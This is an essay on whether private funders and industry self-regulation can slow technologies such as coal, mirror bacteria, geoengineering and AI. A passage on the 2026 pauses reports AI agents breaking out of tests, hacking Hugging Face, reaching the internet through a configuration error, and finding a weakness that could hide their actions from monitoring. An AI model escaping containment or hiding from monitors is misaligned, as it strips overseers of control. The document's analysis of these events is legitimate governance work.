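In 2011 Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, gave $50 million to Beyond Coal, a campaign by the Sierra Club, an American environmental group. He added $30 million in 2015. The campaign's lawyers and organisers fought new coal power plants, challenged permits and pressed state regulators to close old plants. Since then, owners have closed or announced plans to close hundreds of plants.

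American coal production fell 37%, from 1,172 million tons in 2008 to 739 million in 2016, according to a 2017 draft by Coglianese and colleagues. Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock used monthly figures for each state and records of plant closures to separate the causes in the later version, *The Effects of Fuel Prices, Environmental Regulations, and Other Factors* (2018). They attribute 92% of the decline (about 398 million tons) to the falling price of natural gas relative to coal and 6% (about 26 million tons) to environmental regulation.

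The economists Harrison Fell and Daniel Kaffine reached a similar conclusion but gave wind power a larger role, according to *Natural gas prices, not 'war on coal'* (Shipman, 2018). They put the gas prices and wind generation of 2013 into a model of the 2008 electricity market. Utilities in the model cut coal power almost at once, without the new federal rules that the coal industry blamed for coal's decline. Kaffine described the "war on coal" as a fight in the marketplace between gas and coal, in comments published by AAU, an association of American universities.

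These studies limit how much credit the campaign deserves, but neither measures its effect. If a utility closed a plant partly because gas was cheap and partly because lawyers had made repairs expensive, the statistics might attribute most of the closure to cheap gas. A coal plant that campaigners kept from opening does not show up as a fall in production. Environmental groups had also campaigned for the tax credits and state rules that helped wind power grow.

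Bloomberg may have spent his money well even if the campaign caused very little of the decline. Suppose it caused a tenth of the decline due to regulation, or 2.6 million tons of coal a year. Burning that much coal releases about 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and generating the same electricity from gas releases about half as much, so the campaign would have saved 2.5 million tonnes a year. If the effect lasted five years, Bloomberg's $80 million comes to about $6 a tonne, which is very cheap for climate policy. But the campaign would have caused only 0.6% of the fall in coal production. A donor can therefore get excellent value for money while having almost no influence on the overall pace of a large industry.

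### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but life uses only one. Its DNA is right-handed, and it builds proteins from left-handed parts. A bacterium made entirely of the opposite forms might evade immune systems and the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria. If it got out of a laboratory, it could spread widely and kill people, animals and plants.

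Nobody has made a mirror cell, but scientists wanted to. In 2018 the US National Science Foundation, a government funder, gathered 80 or 90 researchers who work on artificial cells. The biologist John Glass later recalled that "not one of us thought this was a bad idea," according to DeMarco in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. The next year the foundation awarded $3 million to design and build mirror cells. BBC Science Focus reports that the European Union and China had paid for similar projects.

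In December 2024 more than 30 scientists from ten countries warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without strong evidence that they would be safe. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the group included Glass and some of the people who had received the $3 million, all of whom had changed their minds after looking into the danger.

Philanthropists have paid for much of what followed. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which brings scientists and officials together to discuss the risk, gets part of its money from Coefficient Giving. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* records a 2024 grant for scientist-led discussions. The fund paid the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject, and they published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

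The warning has spread quickly among official bodies. By July 2026 the World Health Organization and the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers had published explanations of the risk, and the British government had promised to work on it, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter on biological catastrophes. An American and a Chinese arms-control organisation also jointly declared that nobody should ever create mirror organisms. In August the think tank RAND published a strategy for the United States, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises. The strategy recommends working with China early, because after the first successful experiment it may be too late to contain the organism.

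All of these are statements, plans or advice, and none binds a laboratory. In October, the Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* was still calling for global rules and for companies to screen orders of synthetic DNA. Glickstein (2026) wrote in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* on 17 November that mirror life did not yet exist and might take another ten to thirty years to develop.

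It is far too early to call this a success. If nobody has built a mirror bacterium by 2036, the warning may have worked, or building one may just take longer than that, since the original estimate was ten to thirty years. The foundations' share of the credit is also uncertain, because the scientists' own analysis changed their minds. But few examples of restraint have required people to give up so little. DeMarco reports an estimate that building a mirror microbe would cost about half a billion dollars, and the American grant of 2019 covered less than 1% of that. No company was selling anything that depended on the organism. Scientists can still make single mirror molecules for drugs, which is the most useful part of the research.

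*More tedium to call out*, by the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, suggests what might have happened if research on mirror organisms had been an older field. Wain-Hobson examines a 2026 article in which Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall apply three tests of risk and benefit to mirror organisms and conclude that nobody should make them. The two scientists have long defended experiments that make existing viruses more dangerous, and Wain-Hobson argues that those experiments fail the same tests. Imperiale and Casadevall could answer that the virus research has larger benefits. But laboratories, grants and careers also depend on that research, and none depend on mirror bacteria.

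Restraint may become harder as the science advances. Glass pointed out that the techniques for building a mirror cell would also help scientists build ordinary artificial cells, which many want to do. In late 2025 experts from the fund warned that other biological research might accidentally make mirror life easier to create. Scientists would lose much more from limits on that research than from giving up mirror life, which nobody has created.

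### Harvard's balloon

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with fine particles high in the atmosphere. The Harvard scientists David Keith and Frank Keutsch wanted to release a small amount of such particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. They called the project the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. It would have been the first outdoor experiment of its kind, according to Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024), in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*

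Bill Gates was one of the donors. By early 2010 he had given at least $4.5 million of his own money to a fund for climate and geoengineering research that Keith helped to run, though it is unclear how much of his giving later went to SCoPEx. The money paid for equipment and research, but the balloon never flew. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation called off a flight from northern Sweden after protests by environmental and Indigenous groups (Geoengineering Monitor, *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment*, 2024). That flight would have tested the equipment without releasing particles. Harvard announced the end of the project on 18 March 2024 in Shaw and Stock's statement, *An Update on SCoPEx*. Frumkin and Peng, reporters for Harvard's student newspaper, note that the scientists had conceived the idea ten years earlier.

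ETC Group (2024), which had opposed SCoPEx from the beginning, called the cancellation a victory. It was an easy one, because the protesters had to persuade only a university and a Swedish company, both of which cared about their reputations. But in the same statement, ETC Group complained that the United States, Israel, Canada and other countries were going ahead with outdoor work.

Private companies were also active. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to the public. Stardust, which was founded by Israeli scientists and is developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million from investors in October 2025. Earlier that year, a British government agency set aside about £57 million for research that includes small outdoor experiments.

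Gernot Wagner, a climate economist who used to work with the Harvard team, said that when responsible researchers hold back, they leave room for irresponsible ones (Temple, 2024, *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*). The timing only partly supports him. Make Sunsets launched its first balloons while the Harvard team still hoped to fly its experiment, so the cancellation cannot have caused those launches. The protests prevented an experiment that would have published its results, but they seem to have had little effect on the technology. Its basic ingredients are cheap, and anyone who doesn't need a university's approval can get them.

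### The MacArthur Foundation and nuclear weapons

The MacArthur Foundation spent far more than any of the other funders. According to its *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation provided $460 million over three decades to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. Its last big programme spent $100 million between 2015 and 2020, mostly on research groups and advocates. It aimed to make the world rely less on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials countries use to make nuclear bombs.

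The MacArthur Foundation hired outside evaluators, and ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) found no clear path from the programme's work to its longer-term goals. The foundation's staff came to the same conclusion and decided to leave the field in 2023, after a final $30 million of grants.

Bad luck was part of the reason. In 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement that limited Iran's enrichment of uranium, and no grant could have reversed that decision. The programme was also tiny compared with what it opposed. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that American nuclear forces would cost $400 billion over ten years. That averages $40 billion a year, more than 2,000 times MacArthur's annual spending. The four largest technology companies also outspend AI safety funders, but by a smaller ratio.

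The evaluators judged only one of MacArthur's strategies, not everything it had funded since the 1980s. Some of its early grants supported the research behind a 1991 law under which the United States helped former Soviet republics secure and dismantle their weapons. In that case, both governments already wanted what the researchers proposed.

MacArthur's departure itself hurt nuclear security more than the other fields the foundation was leaving, because nuclear security had so few other donors, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets*. The Hewlett Foundation had already left the field. Its nuclear programme began in 2008 and made its last grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015).

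### Is it easier to start a technology than to stop one?

| Case | Private money | Who else mattered | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive pill | About $2 million | Drug companies had the hormone but avoided the market | Several years earlier |
| IR8 rice | About $15.7 million by 1966 | Breeders in Taiwan; governments, later | Some years earlier |
| Beyond Coal | $80 million by 2015 | Producers of cheap gas | Slightly faster decline |
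| Mirror bacteria | Total not known | Scientists who gave up their own goal | Too early to tell |
| SCoPEx | Part of the budget | Protesters, and later private companies | No flight; the field continued |
| Nuclear weapons | $100 million in 2015–2020 | Governments | Little, by the funder's own account |

In the two clearest successes, philanthropy helped start a technology. Pincus and Jennings each needed to succeed only once, because other people wanted the result and copied it, while coal campaigners had to win again at every plant. The new technologies also depended less on continued funding than campaigns did. Farmers could keep planting IR8 whatever Ford and Rockefeller did next, but disarmament advocates had to find a new donor when MacArthur left.

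Philanthropists appear better at starting technologies than at stopping them partly because the results of starting one are easier to see. People can measure a rice harvest directly, but not the delay of a technology. The historical record would therefore make philanthropists look better at starting technologies even if they were equally good at both.

SCoPEx also reverses the pattern, because poorly funded opponents stopped one small experiment that its donors wanted to start. They succeeded because the project needed permission from institutions that disliked controversy. Pincus had critics too, but he had already lost his post at Harvard and worked in his own laboratory. The number of people who can block a project seems to matter as much as whether the funder wants to start or stop it.

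Private money did not defeat a strong commercial or military interest by itself in any of the six cases. McCormick and the two foundations paid for work that companies and governments were neglecting. Bloomberg's opponents were losing customers to gas anyway. MacArthur did face a strong interest, since several governments wanted to keep their weapons, and it made little progress.

A technology is harder to stop once an industry has grown up around it, because the industry gives it defenders with money, but regulators can still make it too expensive to expand. Mirror bacteria and human cloning were stopped before they had industries, while American nuclear power stalled after utilities had been building reactors for years.

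### Stories that foundations tell about themselves

Most accounts of the successes come from people with a reason to admire them. An association of donors describes McCormick as the pill's only funder. Chandler ran the rice institute whose history he wrote, and the institute published his book. The Rockefeller Foundation gives its own version in *Breeding History*. The institute's supporters disagree about who made the important discoveries. Chandler credits the geneticist T. T. Chang with finding that a single gene made the plants short, while *Rice Today*, the institute's magazine, credits Jennings.

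Missing failures are a bigger problem than exaggerated credit. Suppose 40 rich people each spend $2 million on a neglected invention, and two of the inventions change the world. Historians will write about those two, and readers will conclude that $2 million can change the world. In fact, only 5% of the inventions succeeded, at a cost of $40 million per success. Nobody knows how many researchers like Pincus other heirs funded in the 1950s without result.

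MacArthur deserves credit for paying outsiders to judge its programme and publishing their findings. The best-documented failure among the six therefore comes from an unusually candid foundation, and others may have done worse without telling anyone. Failed attempts to stop a technology are especially easy to forget, because the technology carries on and few people hear that anyone tried to stop it.

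So we can't tell from the six cases how often philanthropy works. They are better evidence of the conditions in which it has worked, because the explanations rest on facts the funders had no reason to invent, such as the price of gas or Canada's wheat surplus.

### Coal is the closest match for AI

Of the six technologies, coal is the closest comparison for a funder who wants to slow AI in 2026. Campaigners faced large companies with paying customers, political allies and expensive plants that would run for decades. Those plants needed permits and grid connections, as data centres do, and local opponents could delay them. The funding also seems comparable. Bloomberg gave about $80 million over roughly five years, while AI safety funders may be putting around $55 million into slowing AI in 2026 alone.

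Funders who want to slow AI have no equivalent of cheap gas. Utilities saved money by switching from coal to gas, and their customers got identical electricity. For a company that stops using the most advanced AI, the only cheaper product that does all the same things is another AI model. Market forces produced most of the coal campaign's apparent success, but they encourage AI development. If the six cases are any guide, spending on the same scale as Bloomberg's would have a much smaller effect on AI.

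The argument for stopping AI is closer to the argument about mirror bacteria, because in both cases experts fear something that does not exist yet and that people might be unable to contain once it does. Around 2010, AI was also at a stage closer to that of mirror bacteria, since only a few small teams were trying to build general intelligence and none had a product to sell. Donors who were worried about AI at that time helped start laboratories instead of asking everyone to hold off.

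Even then, holding off would have been harder for AI. Nobody makes money from a half-finished mirror bacterium, but AI becomes more useful at almost every step, and companies were already using it to recognise speech and choose advertisements. The biologists could also give up the dangerous organism and keep the valuable molecules. AI developers could in principle give up the most general systems and keep narrow ones, but by 2026 they were earning most of their money from the general systems.

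## Whether industries slow themselves down

Industry self-regulation means rules that companies or researchers set and enforce on themselves without being legally required to. If it can slow AI, a private funder might only have to help the companies agree, which would cost far less than buying them out. Agreeing would be harder for AI companies than for the biologists who turned against mirror-image bacteria, which nobody was selling. The companies would have to hold back products that earn them billions of dollars every quarter, and each would have to trust its competitors to do the same.

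### Why companies rarely slow down alone

Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to spend an extra six months testing every new model. If both do the extra testing, each makes a profit of $10 billion a year. If neither does, they still split the market, but accidents cut each company's profit to $6 billion. If only one does, its competitor takes most of the customers and earns $14 billion, while the careful company earns $3 billion.

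Each company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip them and earn $6 billion, although they would earn $10 billion if both tested. A fine of more than $4 billion for skipping the tests would solve the problem, because each company would then earn more by testing, whatever the other did.

The companies might both keep testing without the threat of a fine if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each tests until it catches the other cheating, and then stops for good. A company that cheats gains $4 billion in the first year and loses $4 billion in every later year, so by the third year it is worse off than if it had been honest. But if its competitor takes three years to notice, the cheating company gains $12 billion first and is not worse off until the seventh year. Agreements are therefore easier to keep when companies can catch cheating quickly.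 They are hardest to keep when a company expects to win a permanent lead, because its competitors would never get a chance to retaliate.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus precautions wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity towards one another, e, ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

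Suppose there are n teams, and none knows how able any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its precautions slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, and each team wins one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

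If every team knows every other team's ability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in both situations. This counts against the donors who kept funding new laboratories because they distrusted the existing ones, unless the new laboratories made the others more careful or less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues think encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce their number.

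More surprisingly, information adds to the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind can take few precautions without losing the lead. Research that measures and publishes what each company's AI can do might therefore make a race worse. But the model covers only information about ability. Inspectors who check precautions would help companies trust an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes such trust harder to build.

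### Nuclear fission

In early 1939 physicists found that a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits. These neutrons might split more nuclei and cause an explosion. Leo Szilárd asked colleagues in several countries to keep such results from Germany, and some in America delayed their papers. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published in March and April, so the Americans published too. Two days after the April paper appeared, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about nuclear explosives.

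A second attempt in 1940 went better. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them, and a committee decided which ones to hold back. As a result, the discoverers of plutonium did not publish their first papers on it until 1946. Szilárd also persuaded Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about his finding that a reactor could use very pure graphite. German scientists tested graphite, got a discouraging result and relied instead on heavy water, which was extremely scarce. Historians disagree about how much Fermi's silence contributed to that choice.

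Physicists' first attempt to stop publishing nuclear research failed because a single team refused. The second succeeded because physicists had to publish through a few journals and the war had given them a common enemy. But the Americans continued the research after they stopped publishing it, and they had a bomb by 1945.

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have given them DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. Most laboratories used the bacterium *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might have spread.

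As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, with riskier experiments requiring better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

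The complete stop therefore lasted about seven months, and formal rules took about 23 months. Some work with tumour viruses waited until the rules loosened at the end of the decade. That is a real delay, but much shorter than those to nuclear power or human cloning.

The biologists had good reasons to comply. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of the American ones could lose the government grants they depended on. Many scientists also feared that Congress would pass stricter rules if they did nothing. Above all, nobody was yet selling anything made with the technique. Compliance weakened once researchers were racing to copy the gene for insulin. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA before the National Institutes of Health had approved it, and later destroyed the results.

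### The chemical industry

In December 1984, a leak of poisonous gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American chemical industry's trade association made its members adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and dealings with the public. In its early years the programme did not require outside inspections, and the association did not expel companies that failed to meet the codes.

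Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the pollution that plants reported to the federal government, and found that members improved no faster than non-members. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that taking part raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution in their whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

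The cause is uncertain because companies that joined may have differed from the rest in ways that were not measured. The result is still plausible, since a company could use the programme's good name without paying to clean up, and a reputation for self-regulation may have reduced pressure from neighbours and officials. The association later required outside certification.

### Nuclear plant operators

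American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that executives realised an accident at any plant could close all of them. Teams that include engineers from other utilities inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows chief executives how their plants compare with others. The industry's insurer requires utilities to belong to INPO, and a poor grade can raise a plant's premiums.

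INPO also has a government regulator behind it. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had complained about the plant for years without much effect. After the shutdown, it told the company's board that its managers had failed, and the top executives soon left.

The average reactor had roughly seven unplanned emergency shutdowns in 1980, but about one a year by the mid-1990s. The regulator tightened its rules over the same period, so INPO was not responsible for all of the improvement. INPO also had an easier task than an AI inspectorate would. Most utilities then had a regional monopoly, so they could share their methods without losing customers. Safer plants also earned more, because they spent less time shut down. American reactors produced less than 60% of their possible output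 in 1980 and nearly 90% in 2000.

### What made restraint hold

The successful efforts had some way to catch or punish people who broke the rules. Journals could hold back physicists' papers, and biologists could lose their grants. Nuclear operators faced inspectors, an insurer and a regulator with the power to close a plant. Responsible Care had codes, and its members feared another disaster, but it had almost no penalties. A frightening accident can start self-regulation, but it doesn't seem to keep companies following the rules once the fear fades.

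These cases suggest that self-regulation is unlikely to give a funder a long delay. It made two of the fields safer, but the biologists went back to work within months, INPO helped reactors produce more electricity, and the physicists never stopped their research.

### Promises and a letter

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A careful company in the two-company example faces the same problem, because it loses most of its customers if it tests alone. The change also shows that a voluntary promise does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it.

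On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A day later, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories.

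The letter asked for the means to slow AI if that became necessary, so people could sign it without agreeing to slow anything yet. It is still useful evidence of what the staff think. OpenAI's board could not hold out against the company's staff in 2023, but a board whose scientists have publicly asked for a way to slow AI might have their support if it tried to do so.

### The pauses of August and September

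The first pauses followed OpenAI's discovery that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models the company was preparing for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

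In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause was wider but shorter. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped using them internally, then resumed both on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found ways to move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and tightened its network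 restrictions.

The repairs may not have been complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI can do, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

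These pauses show that AI companies will stop valuable work when they lose control of it. In each case the company expected to resume once it had improved its security. No company paused because its models were becoming too capable, which is the kind of pause that people who fear advanced AI want most.

### A pause at one company

One company's pause delays the most advanced AI by at most the length of its lead. If the leading company is two months ahead of its nearest competitor, an 11-day pause may delay the next advance by 11 days, but a six-month pause delays it by only two months, because the competitor then takes the lead. A pause by the second-placed company does not delay the most advanced AI.

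OpenAI's two company-wide stops of known length lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year. The actual delay was shorter, because some research continued and the company could still buy chips and plan its next models. The stops probably delayed the whole field by a few days, or possibly not at all.

This arithmetic makes Anthropic's new policy look more reasonable. If a company without a lead pauses, it hardly slows the field, though it avoids building a dangerous model itself. A company with a long lead can slow the field by pausing and still stay ahead. But every company can claim that its lead is too short, and Armstrong and colleagues show that leaders take the fewest precautions when the race is close.

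A joint pause avoids this problem as long as every company near the front takes part. If all of them stopped for six months, the delay could approach six months, minus any time they made up afterwards. However, competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break competition law.

### Amodei's plan

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must deliberately slow the improvement of their models. His first reason is that AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over much of the internet.

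He proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

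Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. That step is also the easiest, because evaluators can work inside a company that is still developing AI at full speed. But it could make the second step possible, because companies gain less from cheating when it is detected sooner.

Amodei says that "pacing" does not mean halting training. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argues that an extra year or two of safety research now could greatly reduce the danger. Grace considered this argument for pausing late plausible, and Amodei makes it even though he would bear part of the cost.

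He also has a commercial interest in how the slowdown works. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it does not overtake the United States during a slowdown. These restrictions would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors. His essay appeared two months before the company sold shares to the public, and some readers dismissed it as marketing. That suspicion is hard to test, but the proposal would still help if other companies followed it.

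Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, but said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release what they developed. Withholding a model keeps it from the public and from criminals, but the company can still use it to build a better one, which is the danger that worries Amodei most.

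Governments were less encouraging. The commentator Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins." The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

### The White House accord and after

Trump was willing to support rules that did not limit the speed of AI development. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of their boards, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

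The accord improves on the early version of Responsible Care because outsiders are supposed to check the companies' work. But under the accord, an auditor who finds a problem has no insurer or regulator to report it to. The AI companies also compete for the same customers, whereas the nuclear utilities had regional monopolies. The attack on Hugging Face may give the companies the kind of shared fear that utilities had after Three Mile Island. Amodei has urged every AI company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

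By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without people in control. He says Anthropic has voluntarily taken first steps towards following these principles. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable," but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

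Amodei offers another way to encourage restraint, which he calls a race to the top. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies usually become interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This is plausible because good researchers are scarce. It works best for practices that cost little, since a company will not give up months of revenue to attract a few recruits. He also admits that a company influences its competitors more when it leads the field, but that staying ahead speeds the field up.

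### What private funders have contributed

The pauses of 2026 followed failures at the companies and were not caused by donors, but donors helped pay for the people who investigated those failures. Redwood and METR examined the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei cites METR's account in his essay. Coefficient Giving is paying for Redwood's expansion. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a $775,000 grant from Tallinn to METR, with up to $1.426 million more in matching money. Without those groups, the companies could have investigated themselves with fewer outsiders watching.

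Independent evaluators need money outside the companies' control. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, took no payment for an audit involving Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of some companies' models. Its head, Miles Brundage, has suggested that the industry could pool money for audits on a larger scale. Utilities already fund INPO this way, and its inspectors grade them. Pooled funding is safer than letting each company hire its own auditor, because no company can dismiss an auditor who criticises it.

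Companies and donors have sometimes funded research together. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* has raised more than $10 million for independent research since 2023 from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tallinn and several foundations. The Forum, an industry body that those four companies founded, has managed the fund directly since 2025, so the fund is less suitable for research that might embarrass them.

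Tallinn has also financed the most direct attempt to make AI companies inspect one another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between frontier laboratories. Inspectors would look for security failures before a model's release, such as leaks or an AI escaping from its test environment. Tallinn is providing the first $5 million and will add $1 for every $2 that other funders give, up to another $5 million. Other funders would have to give $10 million for the prize to reach its maximum.

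The idea resembles the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose inspectors include engineers from other utilities. People who build frontier models know where to look for mistakes, and independent supervisors could limit what these inspectors learn about a competitor's secrets. According to Manifund, the prize has no deadline or formal application. The fund will also consider grants to help companies prepare.

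Even $20 million is too little to persuade a reluctant AI company to accept inspections, since OpenAI earned that much in less than five hours in the third quarter of 2026. The prize could still pay for lawyers, supervisors and secure equipment, and it gives willing executives a concrete proposal to take to their competitors. The same fund also backs some of the necessary technology, including through a 2026 grant of about $600,000 to TamperSec, which works on hardware security for verifying how people use AI. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that philanthropists fund more prizes of this kind, with competitions to develop verification methods.

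The prize would reward companies for letting inspectors in, but it has no penalties comparable to those behind INPO. If inspectors found that a laboratory could not contain its models, they could tell its managers and perhaps its competitors, but they could not raise its insurance premiums or order it to stop training.

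## Whether private money can win binding public limits

Unlike private inspectors, governments can order a company to stop training, fine developers, refuse permits for data centres and forbid training runs above a set size. Their rules bind every company in their territory, including those that would never join a voluntary pause. Many people who want AI slowed therefore think only governments can do it, and a funder who agrees has to win over voters and officials. American tax and election law limits how donors may do this.

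### What donors may legally pay for

Many rich American donors keep their charitable money in a private foundation, a charity funded by one or a few sources. A foundation pays a tax on any money it spends on lobbying, or trying to influence legislation. The tax is high enough to work as a ban, according to *Lobbying activity of section 501(c)(3) private foundations*, published by the federal tax authority, the IRS. The IRS counts ballot measures as legislation, so a foundation effectively cannot pay for a ballot campaign to cap data centres in a town.

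The IRS's *Taxable expenditures* explains that foundations may still fund public discussion of a broad problem if it does not address the merits of a specific bill. Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, adds that contacting government agencies about matters other than legislation is generally not lobbying. This exception is useful for AI because the Commerce Department sets the export rules for advanced chips, one of the inputs that developers find hardest to replace. A foundation could pay experts to argue for tightening those rules, but not to argue for a bill in Congress.

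Public charities, which raise money from many sources, may do some lobbying. Under one test they can choose, their lobbying budget can be up to 20% of their first $500,000 in annual spending plus a falling share of the rest, with a limit of $1 million a year, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. A charity the size of PauseAI US, with a budget of $440,000, could spend $88,000 on lobbying. A charity reaches the $1 million limit when its total spending is $17 million a year. A foundation can give a public charity general support as long as it does not earmark the money for lobbying.

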